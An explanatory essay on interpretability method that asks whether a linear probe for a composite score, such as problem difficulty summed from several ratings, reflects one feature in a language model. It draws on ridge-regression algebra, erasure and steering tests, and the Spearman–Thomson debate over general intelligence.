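# Can a score that adds up several ratings be one linear feature inside a neural network?

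## Probes, composite scores and what "one feature" can mean

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a neural network. A researcher fits the probe's weights to predict a label and leaves the network unchanged. Probes take little compute, and researchers use them to find out what information a network, now usually a language model, holds about its input, such as whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, or how hard a problem is. Many of these labels are composite scores, single numbers made by adding or averaging several ratings, or by grouping several kinds of case under one name.

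Suppose annotators give each maths problem three ratings from 1 to 5, for the number of steps in its solution, the background knowledge it needs and the ambiguity of its wording. A researcher adds the three ratings (the parts) into a difficulty score from 3 to 15, fits a probe to a language model's activations, and finds that the probe predicts the score well on new problems. The network may have a variable for that sum. But it may instead hold three separate quantities that it never adds up, and the probe would predict the score just as well.

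### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. A stack of layers then transforms these lists. The numbers at a given layer are called activations, and each list is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. The Bau Lab, which teaches a course on interpretability, credits the idea to a post by the AI company Anthropic.

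In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that linear probes succeed because much of a transformer reads the residual stream through plain matrix multiplication. They argue that any feature read this way has to lie along the same directions in every context. As a counterexample, they built a small transformer with a nonlinear final stage. It learned modular division to about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations managed about 20%. A network can therefore depend on information that a linear probe misses, at least when the network itself reads that information nonlinearly.

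The probe's prediction is w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations, w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. The vector w defines a direction in activation space. For numerical scores, researchers usually fit w by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because there are often more activations than examples. For two classes, they use logistic regression, which turns w·h + b into a probability, or subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other (the difference of means). *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) uses a typical procedure for maths problems, fitting a separate probe for every layer and every token position after the prompt on 80% of the problems and testing on the other 20%.

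R² is the usual measure of how well a probe predicts a numerical score. It compares the probe's squared error with the error of always guessing the average, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. In *Inside the Scorer* (2026), a study of ridge probes for the marks that human graders gave to test answers, probes on the last layer had a negative R² in 14 of 75 combinations of model and test part. A positive R² also needs a baseline, because longer problems tend to be harder and length can be measured without a network. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) fits the same kind of probe to five surface descriptors of the prompt, including its length, as a baseline. On programming problems, probes on the reasoning models' activations reached peak R² values of 0.22 to 0.37, well above that baseline.

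Spearman correlation measures only how well the probe puts the examples in the right order. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to check whether five ways of fitting a probe for one behaviour give the same direction. Low values need careful interpretation because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) raise this point in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* against some published claims that concepts are independent. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions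 typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 between two probes is therefore much higher than chance would produce, though the probes' directions are still far from identical.

The methods above only read the network, while steering and erasure change its activations. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs and observes the effect on the output. In erasure, the researcher removes whatever linearly predicts a label from the activations, then checks what a new probe can still predict or how the network's behaviour has changed. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 version called amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues removed a property direction by direction and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.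 They found that how well a probe could predict a property did not correlate with how much the network's task depended on it.

### Reflective and formative scores

Social scientists were arguing about what a sum of ratings measures long before anyone probed a network, and two of their models are useful here. In the reflective model an underlying variable causes the ratings:

rating_k = loading_k × variable + error_k

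Here k numbers the ratings, and the loading is how strongly the variable affects rating k. For example, three thermometers in a feverish patient's ear, mouth and armpit give readings that rise and fall together because they all depend on one body temperature, though each has its own error. With one thermometer removed, the other two still estimate the same temperature, but less precisely. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) uses a set of mediocre thermometers as its standard example of this model. Factor analysis, the statistical method that explains correlations among many measures by a few unobserved variables, assumes the same model.

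In the formative model the ratings together define the score:

score = sum of weight_k × rating_k

A cost-of-living index combines rents, food prices and fares, each weighted by its share of a household's budget. Rents can rise while food gets cheaper without making the index less valid, but an index that left out rents would measure something else. Kruasom (2026) points out in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that changing the components or the weights changes what the number means.

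Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, date the wide awareness of this distinction to a 1991 article by Bollen and Lennox, but they think two categories are too few. Some formative ratings are causes of a variable that exists in its own right. Changing jobs, divorcing and moving house all add to a person's exposure to stress, but so do things that no questionnaire lists, so the equation needs a leftover term for the omitted causes. Other formative scores are exact weighted sums that an analyst creates for convenience from variables that need not share a concept. One questionnaire can also mix causes of a variable with its effects, and adding up all the answers hides the difference. In Bollen and Bauldry's example from an American survey, a recent stay in hospital helps cause a person's perceived health, while satisfaction with one's health is an effect of it.

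The idea of formative causes is disputed. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) titled their defence of it *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report*. Correlations among the ratings cannot settle which model is right either. Kruasom notes that shared wording or a common method can make ratings agree without any common cause, and that a good statistical fit does not establish the direction of causation.

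### Four structures inside a network

Social scientists ask what lies behind the ratings, while a probe tests what the network stores, and the answers can differ. Long solutions may tend to need more knowledge, which makes the two ratings correlate across the collection, but the network may still represent steps and knowledge separately. At least four structures are compatible with a successful probe for the sum. We can picture each as a control panel on a machine.

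- With separate parts, the panel has three gauges, for steps, knowledge and ambiguity. An inspector adds up the readings on a notepad, and no wire leads from the notepad back into the machine. The sum exists only in the probe.
- With a common cause, the panel has one gauge. Three inspectors read it through scratched glass and write down slightly different numbers. The network holds one variable, something like overall hardness, and the three ratings are noisy reflections of it.
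- With a computed sum, the panel has three gauges, and wires from all of them run to a fourth that shows the total. A valve opens and shuts with the fourth. The network stores the parts, then combines them into one direction that later layers read.
- With a general-plus-specific structure, one large gauge shows what the three parts share, and a small gauge beside it for each part shows how far that part departs from the shared level. A shared direction coexists with further directions peculiar to each part.

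The common cause is the reflective model applied inside the network. A formative score can also correspond to something real there, even though a researcher defined it by adding up ratings. If the network's output has to depend on the total (say, because harder problems call for longer answers, whatever makes them hard), training may well produce a direction that represents the total. The parts then cause this internal total, much as life events cause stress in Bollen and Bauldry's example. The network need not use the researcher's weights. It might give steps double weight and nearly ignore ambiguity, and a probe for the equal-weight sum would still correlate with the network's total, perhaps strongly.

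### Readable, unified, used

Three claims tend to run together when a probe succeeds, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

In the weakest sense, "one feature" means that the score can be read along a direction. A high R² or AUROC on new data supports only this, and does not establish what the direction measures. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a two-line proof. Let T be the target and N some other attribute, each either 0 or 1. The scores T and T + αN, with α between 0 and 1, both rank every positive case above every negative one, so both reach an AUROC of 1. But when N changes and T does not, only the score T + αN changes.

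Klein also measured this effect in probes meant to score a restaurant review's opinion of the service. In the training data, that opinion agreed with the review's opinion of the food 90% of the time. Among Qwen2.5-7B probes with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 46% to 89% of the gap between good and bad service. Training on data without the correlation reduced this to between 2% and 28%. The probes trained on correlated data had unintentionally become composite scores. Klein treats this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the attribute it is named after.

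A stronger claim is that one variable accounts for all the parts. For the maths problems, this would mean that once the variable's value is fixed, the activations contain no further information about how much of the score comes from steps and how much from ambiguity. A probe's accuracy on the sum is not evidence either way. We can test the claim by probing each part separately, by erasing the shared direction and checking what remains, and by measuring transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one kind of case works on another.

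The strongest claim is that the network uses the variable. Lee and colleagues criticize the literature for often conflating forming a representation with using it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction and add that an intervention can show that a component matters to the output without showing what the component does.

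The features most aligned with a probe can differ greatly from those that most influence the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of many candidate features, few of them active at once. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top features in the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing the features at the top of both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that were only highly aligned with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's direction as a whole did affect behaviour, but most of the features most aligned with it contributed little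 to that effect.

For a composite score this is a serious complication. Steering along the direction of a difficulty probe may push up steps, knowledge and ambiguity together. If the model then writes longer answers, the cause could be the total or it could be the steps alone. Evidence of use has to show that behaviour follows the total, whichever part supplies it. (The ordering of the claims is also not quite a ladder: a network with a computed sum uses the total even though no single variable lies behind the parts.)

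### Directions, and features that need more than one

Researchers usually cite the linear representation hypothesis to justify treating a probe's direction as a feature. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic formulated it in 2022 as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone invoking the hypothesis should name the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether the claim is about the feature's formation or its use.

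The choice of feature alone can decide whether a linear probe works. Researchers first tried linear probes for black and white stones in a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, and these reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. Probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%, because the network encoded the board linearly by whose stone was on each square, not by its color.

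Even where the hypothesis holds, it does not determine which readable directions count as features. If the ratings for steps, knowledge and ambiguity each have a direction, their sum can also be read along a single direction.

A feature may also need more than one dimension. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the company's earlier definition had combined two separate ideas. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that representations behave linearly, meaning that features combine by addition and a feature's vector gets longer as the feature becomes more intense. Olah considers linearity the deeper idea and thinks it is compatible with multidimensional features.

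*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) prompted the clarification. It proposed a test for when a feature of several dimensions is more than a collection of simpler ones. The test treats the feature's values, over all the inputs on which it is active, as a cloud of points. The cloud can be rotated and shifted in any way, and its coordinates are then split into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift makes the groups statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or divides the inputs into cases that never activate both groups at once. The paper's example of independence is latitude and longitude. Its example of the second case is dog breeds, where an animal has one breed or another. If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible.

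Engels and colleagues found such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, where the days of the week lie in order around a circle. The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, however the circle is rotated. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months. Olah cautioned that one could still describe such a feature as a collection of one-dimensional features. Continuity would favour a single feature, for instance if midnight on Tuesday fell between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle. Engels and colleagues did find that the circle respects continuous time.

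The definition has an odd consequence for the maths problems. Suppose the network stores the three ratings along three perpendicular directions, on equal scales, and the ratings follow a joint normal distribution across the collection, with equal spreads and equal positive correlations. A normal distribution can always be rotated until its axes are independent, as Engels and colleagues remark, so the three-dimensional feature is reducible. One of the independent axes is the direction of the sum. That axis results from the correlations in the collection, and it would be there even if the network never added the ratings up.

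## Why a probe for a sum succeeds when its parts can be read

If ridge probes can read a maths problem's ratings for steps, knowledge and ambiguity, a ridge probe can also read their sum. This follows from how ridge regression works, regardless of what the network does with the three ratings.

### The probe for a sum is the sum of the probes

Take a matrix H with one row of activations per problem and a column y with the problems' scores, and subtract the averages from both so that the constant b drops out. Ridge regression picks the weights w that minimise ‖y − Hw‖² + λ‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives (HᵀH + λI)w = Hᵀy, with I the identity matrix, so

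w(y) = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) credits this formula to Hoerl and Kennard (1970). The scores appear only once, at the end, and the matrix in front of them depends only on the activations and the penalty. With three ratings,

w(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = w(y₁) + w(y₂) + w(y₃)

A researcher who has fitted probes for steps, knowledge and ambiguity can add them to get the probe for the total. Its prediction for any problem, including new ones, is exactly the sum of the three predictions, so fitting it separately gives no new information about the network. The same is true of weighted totals. If steps count double, the researcher doubles the steps probe before adding it to the others.

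The probe for the total equals the sum of the probes for its parts only if all of them use the same problems, layer, token position, activation scaling and ridge penalty λ. Researchers often tune λ separately for each target, which makes the equality only approximate, but refitting every probe with one λ restores it. The equality fails for logistic probes because their weights are not a linear function of the labels. It also fails if the total is turned into a yes-or-no label, such as "hard" for a total of 10 or more, because that label is no longer the sum of the ratings. The direction found with such a label may still be close to the sum, however. If activations and ratings are jointly normal, the difference in mean activations between hard and easy problems has the same direction as the covariance of the activations with the total, which is the sum of their covariances with the parts.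 Real activations are only approximately normal.

Some composites combine categories of examples instead of adding ratings, and a similar rule applies to their difference of means. Suppose half of a set of harmful requests are about weapons, 30% about fraud and 20% about harassment. The pooled "harmful" direction is exactly 0.5 times the weapons direction plus 0.3 times the fraud direction plus 0.2 times the harassment direction, as long as the pooled direction and the three category directions all use the same harmless requests for comparison.

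This does not show that networks combine concepts by addition. When researchers extract a direction for a combination from its own examples, it need not equal the sum of the directions for its parts. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports such a case for pairs of personality functions. If a pair's direction were an exact linear combination of the two single-function directions, nothing would remain after projecting out the plane they span. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the remainder was about half of what unrelated directions left, which is still substantial.

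### How accurate the probe for the sum will be

If the predictions add, so do the errors. Write e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the errors of the three part probes on new problems, and assume that they average zero. Then

1 − R²(sum) = Var(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) / Var(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

Suppose each of the three ratings has a variance of 1 and the probe for each has an R² of 0.6, so each error has a variance of 0.4. If the errors are uncorrelated, their sum has a variance of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the ratings are also uncorrelated, their sum has a variance of 3, and R² for the sum is 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.60, the same as for each part. If the ratings instead correlate at 0.5, the variance of their sum rises to 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, and R² rises to 1 − 1.2/6 = 0.80. The network represents each part no better than before, but R² is higher because the correlated ratings reinforce one another in the sum while the errors partly cancel.

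For three equally readable parts, with correlation r between the ratings and ρ between the errors, the general formula is

1 − R²(sum) = (1 − R²(part)) × (1 + 2ρ) / (1 + 2r)

The sum is easier to read than its parts when the probes' errors correlate less than the ratings do. It is harder to read when the errors correlate more, for instance because all three probes misjudge problems with unusual formatting.

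Psychometricians have used the same arithmetic for decades to work out the reliability of a total score. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that does not come from measurement error. *On the reliability of a weighted composite* (Mosier, 1943) derives the general formula for a weighted total, which includes the older Spearman–Brown formula for lengthening a test as a special case. *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores* (He, 2009), a report for England's exam regulator, notes that two correlated components can form a composite more reliable than either. By its formula, two papers with a reliability of 0.6 each and a correlation of 0.5 make a total with a reliability of 0.73. With the same figures, a maths paper and a French paper would give the same result as two maths papers.

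A common cause produces much the same pattern. Suppose the network perfectly stores one variable and nothing else, and half of each rating's variance comes from that variable and half from independent noise. The ratings again correlate at 0.5. The stored variable explains 0.50 of the variance in each rating. Noise contributes 1.5 of the sum's variance of 6, so the variable explains 0.75 of the variance in the sum. These values are close to the other network's 0.60 for the parts and 0.80 for the sum. Being able to read a sum better than any of its parts is therefore no evidence that the network has a single variable for it.

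The two networks do differ in how strongly the part probes' predictions correlate. With a common cause, the correlation is 1 because all three probes read the same variable. In the example with separate parts, it is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, because the probes' errors are uncorrelated and the predictions therefore account for all of the ratings' covariance. Researchers who train only a probe for the sum can't see this difference, because the sum's R² doesn't reveal it.

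### Probes that read only one part

A probe can also predict a sum well by picking up only one of its parts. With three standardised ratings that correlate at r, the correlation between one rating and the total is √((1 + 2r)/3). At r = 0.5 this is 0.82, so a probe that read only the number of steps, but read it perfectly, would reach an R² of 0.67 for "difficulty". A probe with an R² of 0.5 for steps would still explain a third of the variance in the total. At r = 0.8 the correlation between one rating and the total would be 0.93.

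A simple check is to regress the probe's output on all three ratings at once. If the probe reads only steps, the coefficients for knowledge and ambiguity will be near zero, even if its output correlates strongly with the total score. Another check is to compare problems that have the same number of steps but differ in the other two ratings.

High correlations are equally uninformative about the weights. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) summarises a theorem by Wilks (1938) as showing that virtually any weighting of enough positively correlated predictors yields the same prediction. Wainer added that if the true standardised weights of k independent predictors are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing them all with 0.5 reduces the variance explained by less than k/96. The correct figure is k/48, because the average squared distance from the middle of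 that interval is 1/48. This is still only about 6% for three predictors, and the loss is generally smaller when the predictors are correlated.

A researcher's choice of weights is therefore almost impossible to confirm from a probe's accuracy. When each pair of ratings correlates at 0.5, a total that counts steps twice, knowledge once and ambiguity not at all still correlates at 0.93 with the equal-weight total.

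### Tests that tell three parts from one variable

Suppose one idealised network perfectly stores three independent ratings, on equal scales, along perpendicular directions, and another stores a single variable that all three ratings reflect. Every test below except steering along the sum distinguishes the two networks.

| Test | Three stored parts | One stored variable |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the stacked part probes | 3 | 1 |
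| R² of one part after erasing the sum | 2/3 | 0 |
| Transfer from items where only part 1 varies to items where only part 2 varies | none | full |
| Steering along the sum direction | behaviour changes | behaviour changes |
| Steering along what remains of one part's direction | behaviour tied to that part changes | no more effect than a random direction |

The rank test stacks the three weight vectors as the rows of a matrix and counts how many independent directions they span. In real data, noise makes the count 3 every time, so researchers look at the singular values, which measure how much of the three vectors lies along each direction. If the vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, each direction accounts for a third of the sum of the squared singular values, while if they are identical, the first direction accounts for all of it.

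An intermediate result is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built directions for angry, happy, sad and surprised speech in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, by subtracting the average for neutral recordings from the average for each emotion. One shared direction carried 61% to 64% of the total squared length at the three layers examined. Subtracting the same neutral average from all four can produce a share this large even without a common variable. If the five averages were equally far from one another, every pair of directions would have a cosine of 0.5 and the shared direction would carry 62.5%.

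Kuli's comparison across speakers is more informative. Directions for anger built from two separate halves of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly above the 0.60 between anger in one half and surprise in the other. The sadness directions from the two halves were much closer to each other than to the direction for any other emotion, by a margin of 0.58. So sadness has its own direction, but the evidence that anger and surprise have separate directions is weak, at least when the directions are built from differences of means.

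Erasing the sum tests whether any information about a part remains without it. *LEACE* (2023) rescales the activations until they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, removes whatever covaries with the label, and reverses the rescaling. Among linear methods that leave no covariance with the label, it changes the activations least. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a single score, it removes at most one direction in the rescaled space. If the network stores three independent parts, the other two dimensions remain. A probe for steps can still read y₁ − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/3, the amount by which steps exceeds the average of the three ratings. This has a variance of 2/3, so the R² for steps is 2/3, although no linear probe can now predict the total. If the network stores only one variable, erasing it leaves nothing to read about any part.

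After the erasure, the informative number is the R² of the parts, because a probe is guaranteed to fail to predict the sum on the data used for the erasure. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about truth probes. Removing one direction is enough to hide a two-way label from linear probes, so successful erasure does not show whether the mechanism has one dimension or eight. To bound the number of dimensions, the paper uses distributed alignment search, which swaps a k-dimensional slice of the activations between a correct and an incorrect answer and checks, for different values of k, whether the model's prediction flips.

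Correlated ratings shrink the contrast in an erasure test. If the ratings have correlation r, the expected R² of a perfectly stored part falls from 2/3 to 2(1 − r)/3, which is 0.33 at r = 0.5 and 0.07 at r = 0.9. The test therefore needs problems on which the ratings vary independently. It also needs data that was not used to find the erased directions. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors by language models, removing three directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to find them. When the directions came from one half of the data and the test used the other half, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

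For the transfer test, a researcher would write one set of problems that differ only in the number of steps and another that differ only in the knowledge they need. If the model represents steps and knowledge separately, a probe trained on the first set reads the steps direction, which does not change in the second set, so the probe does not transfer at all. If the model has a single variable for hardness, extra steps and extra knowledge both change it, so the probe transfers fully. The comparison group also matters when the composite pools categories. A probe trained to separate weapons requests from harmless ones may do well at separating fraud requests from the same harmless ones because it recognises the harmless set.

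The four structures from the previous section make the results harder to interpret. Suppose the network stores three parts and also computes their total along a fourth direction. The rank is still 3 and the R² after erasure is still 2/3, because the total is a linear combination of the parts and adds no information that a linear probe could use. These two tests can therefore rule out a single variable but not a computed sum. A computed sum does change the result of the transfer test. On problems where only steps vary, activations change along the steps direction and the total direction together, so a probe trained with ridge regression puts weight on both. If the total moves as far in activation space as the part does, the probe will predict half of the true change on problems where only knowledge varies. It could still rank those problems perfectly, so a researcher who reports only AUROC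 or Spearman correlation would mistake this half-transfer for the full transfer of a single variable.

A low R² for a part also doesn't prove that the part is absent, because the network may represent it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, which is known as superposition. Each concept adds its own vector to the activations, but a linear probe may still be unable to recover it. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions to recover them and linear methods need about 20,000. Typical language models have a few thousand dimensions.

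### Steering along the sum and along the remainder

Researchers often steer a network along a probe's direction to show that the direction is real. For a composite score, this does not reveal which structure the network has. In the idealised network with three parts, the direction for the sum is v₁ + v₂ + v₃, where each v is the direction of one rating. Adding it raises all three ratings, so behaviour changes just as it would with a single variable or a computed total.

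A better test first removes what the part directions share. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the operation, which subtracts from a steering vector its projection onto the shared directions before adding it to the activations. Applied to the steps direction, it leaves

v₁ − (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/3 = (2/3)v₁ − (1/3)v₂ − (1/3)v₃

Adding this vector makes a problem look higher on steps and lower on knowledge and ambiguity, without changing the total. If the network stores steps separately and uses that information, anything that depends on steps should change. If the network has only one variable, the vector is noise from fitting the probes and should have no more effect than a random vector of the same length.

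This test can also provide evidence that the network computes the sum. If a behaviour depends only on the total, pushing along any one part should change it, and by the same amount for each part if they have equal weight. Raising steps and lowering knowledge to match should not change it. The researcher has to intervene before the layer where the network adds the parts. Together with a rank of 3, these results would be difficult to explain in any other way.

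Kuli tried the remainder test on the four emotions, with another model scoring how each clip sounded. Removing the shared direction hardly changed the average "sad" score under sad steering, which went from 0.647 to 0.701, but it cut the "angry" score under angry steering from 0.184 to 0.016. Removing only half of the shared component raised the "angry" score to 0.288, so steering towards anger seems to need some of the shared direction along with anger's own.

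A probe could tell anger, happiness and surprise apart in Moshi with 66% to 68% accuracy at the two later steering layers, compared with 33% for guessing, so we shouldn't conclude that Moshi doesn't distinguish them. An effect from the remainder is good evidence for a separate part, but finding no effect is weak evidence against one, partly because Kuli scaled every vector to the same length before adding it to the activations, which magnified the estimation noise in small remainders.

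Another reason is that the best direction for reading a concept is generally not the best for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, from a probe adjusted for the activations' covariance to the plain difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering lay closer to the difference of means than the best probe did. If a ridge probe's remainder gives a null result, the test should at least be repeated with differences of means.

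### Readable features that take up little of the network

So far the sum has been readable because its parts were, but probes can also read combinations that are not weighted sums of their parts. A 2024 experiment on the language model LLaMA-2-13B used statements about the locations of cities, some of them negated, with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. Linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or was negated, but not both. This combination is called XOR, and no weighted sum of the two properties produces it. The model had no obvious use for it. Other arbitrary pairs of properties gave similar results, although an attempt with a different model and dataset reached at most 75% accuracy. Interpretability researchers disagreed about whether the model computed such combinations because they were useful or as a by-product of other work. The XOR accounted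 for much less of the variation in the activations than the two simple properties did.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) measures that kind of difference in vision models. It begins with a simulation in which two hidden coordinates pass through a fixed random transformation and then a small neural network. Even when the small network was untrained, with random weights, a linear probe recovered the two coordinates with an R² close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. With enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity.

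Their main remedy is reverse predictivity. An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the activations (forward R²). The reverse probe predicts the activations from the factors, and its R² is the share of the activations' total variance that the factors linearly explain. For the random networks, reverse R² stayed near 0.2 regardless of width. It also distinguished between two trained networks of width 1,024 that differed only in whether training penalized large weights. Both had a forward R² of 1.000, but reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it.

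Real vision models scored far lower. On synthetic scenes with people and animals, a probe on the pretrained model DINOv3-B/16 recovered their positions with an R² of 0.88, but those positions explained only 18% of the variance in the model's activations. For an untrained copy, the values were 0.33 and 2%. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had the highest forward R² and the lowest reverse R². Because a few factors can't explain all the variance, Kutluozen and colleagues also compute a ceiling, which for a single factor is the share of variance along the activations' largest principal direction. None of the pretrained encoders they tested scored much above half its ceiling.

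An important factor can have a low reverse R². Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure underrates factors that account for little variance, share directions with other factors or lie along a curve. They expect it to carry over to language models but did not test any.

For a composite, it would be useful to run the reverse probe twice, once from the sum alone and once from the three parts together. Suppose the ratings account for 3% of the variance in the activations. If the network stores three independent parts, the parts together explain 3% and the sum only 1%. If it stores a single variable that the ratings measure without error, the sum explains the full 3% and the parts add nothing. If the ratings are noisy, the parts still add nothing beyond the sum, provided each rating reflects the variable equally well.

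Comparing the sum with its ceiling would be misleading here. If three stored ratings have equal positive correlations, their sum is their largest principal direction, so it would reach 100% of its ceiling in a network that stored only those ratings.

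## General intelligence: what a general factor does and does not show

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a total score on mental tests measures one thing. Researchers who probe a network's activations for a sum of ratings face the same difficulty, because when the parts are correlated, their total behaves like a single measure whether or not they have a single cause.

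The argument goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared how well schoolchildren could tell sounds, lights and weights apart with estimates of their intelligence. Children who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. Scores on tests of mental ability all correlate positively, some strongly and some weakly, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. It appears in many populations and many kinds of task, and both sides of the dispute accept it. Spearman explained it by proposing that every test draws on one general factor, g, which he later described as mental energy.

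### One factor and a table of correlations

Spearman's idea grew into factor analysis. With a single factor, it is the reflective model written for all the tests at once:

x = Lf + e

Here x lists a person's standardised test scores, L the loadings and e the part specific to each test, while f is the person's level on the factor, which has a variance of 1 across people. The specific parts are uncorrelated with f and with one another, so two tests correlate only through f, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Take invented loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for visual puzzles and 0.6 for memory span. The model then gives these correlations:

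| | Arithmetic | Visual puzzles | Memory span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Visual puzzles | | | 0.42 |

An analyst can calculate the loadings from the table of correlations alone. For instance, the squared loading of vocabulary is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. A single factor may not fit the table, because four loadings have to reproduce six correlations. It fits only if 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 are equal, and here each product is 0.3024. If vocabulary and arithmetic correlated at 0.80 instead, no single factor could reproduce the table. Spearman used such equalities to test for a general factor.

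With several factors, L becomes a table with one column per factor, and the solution is no longer unique because rotating the factors changes the loadings but not the correlations the model predicts. Researchers therefore choose a rotation that makes the loadings easy to interpret. They usually need several correlated factors to model real intelligence tests, and g is then what those factors have in common.

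### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson, who argued with Spearman for decades, thought that this test could not rule out group factors, which only some of the tests share. Spearman had reasoned that group factors would produce clusters of tests, with high correlations inside each cluster and low ones between clusters. Thomson objected that this holds only if the groups do not overlap.

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) built a counterexample from dice. The score on each of ten imaginary tests was the total of a set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests. If one test has 20 dice, another has 21, and they share five, their expected correlation is 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

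Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's criterion should come out at about 1 when there is a general factor. The dice tests had no general factor, but they gave 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version. Thomson also calculated the correlations for ten tests that did have a general factor, 19 dice common to them all. These correlations differed from those of the first tests by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling the two sets apart would take more than 1,000 boys. He concluded that the correlations left open whether general ability exists.

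Thomson had arranged the overlaps in that experiment by hand. In his later sampling theory he left them to chance. Suppose the mind has N independent elements of equal variance, and test i draws at random on a share p_i of them. Two tests then have p_i p_j N elements in common on average, and their scores have variances of p_i N and p_j N, so the expected correlation is

p_i p_j N / √(p_i N × p_j N) = √(p_i p_j)

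One factor with loadings of √p_i and √p_j gives the same value. Tests that draw on shares of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36 would therefore reproduce the table above without any general factor.

For a simpler case, suppose there are 1,000 elements and each test draws on a random half of them (p = 0.5). Two tests share about 250 of their 500 elements, so they correlate at about 0.5. The correlations vary little from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of only 0.016. Factor analysis would give every test a loading of 0.71 on a general factor that explains half of its variance. With only ten elements, the standard deviation would be 0.17, so the correlations would be much less uniform.

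The total of all 1,000 elements behaves like g here. Each test correlates with the total at 0.71, and among people with the same total, the correlations between tests average zero. A sum of independent parts can therefore satisfy the equations of the one-factor model without being a common cause. Two people with the same total may have quite different elements. Training that improved a single element would help only the tests that draw on it, about half of them, whereas raising Spearman's f would raise every score.

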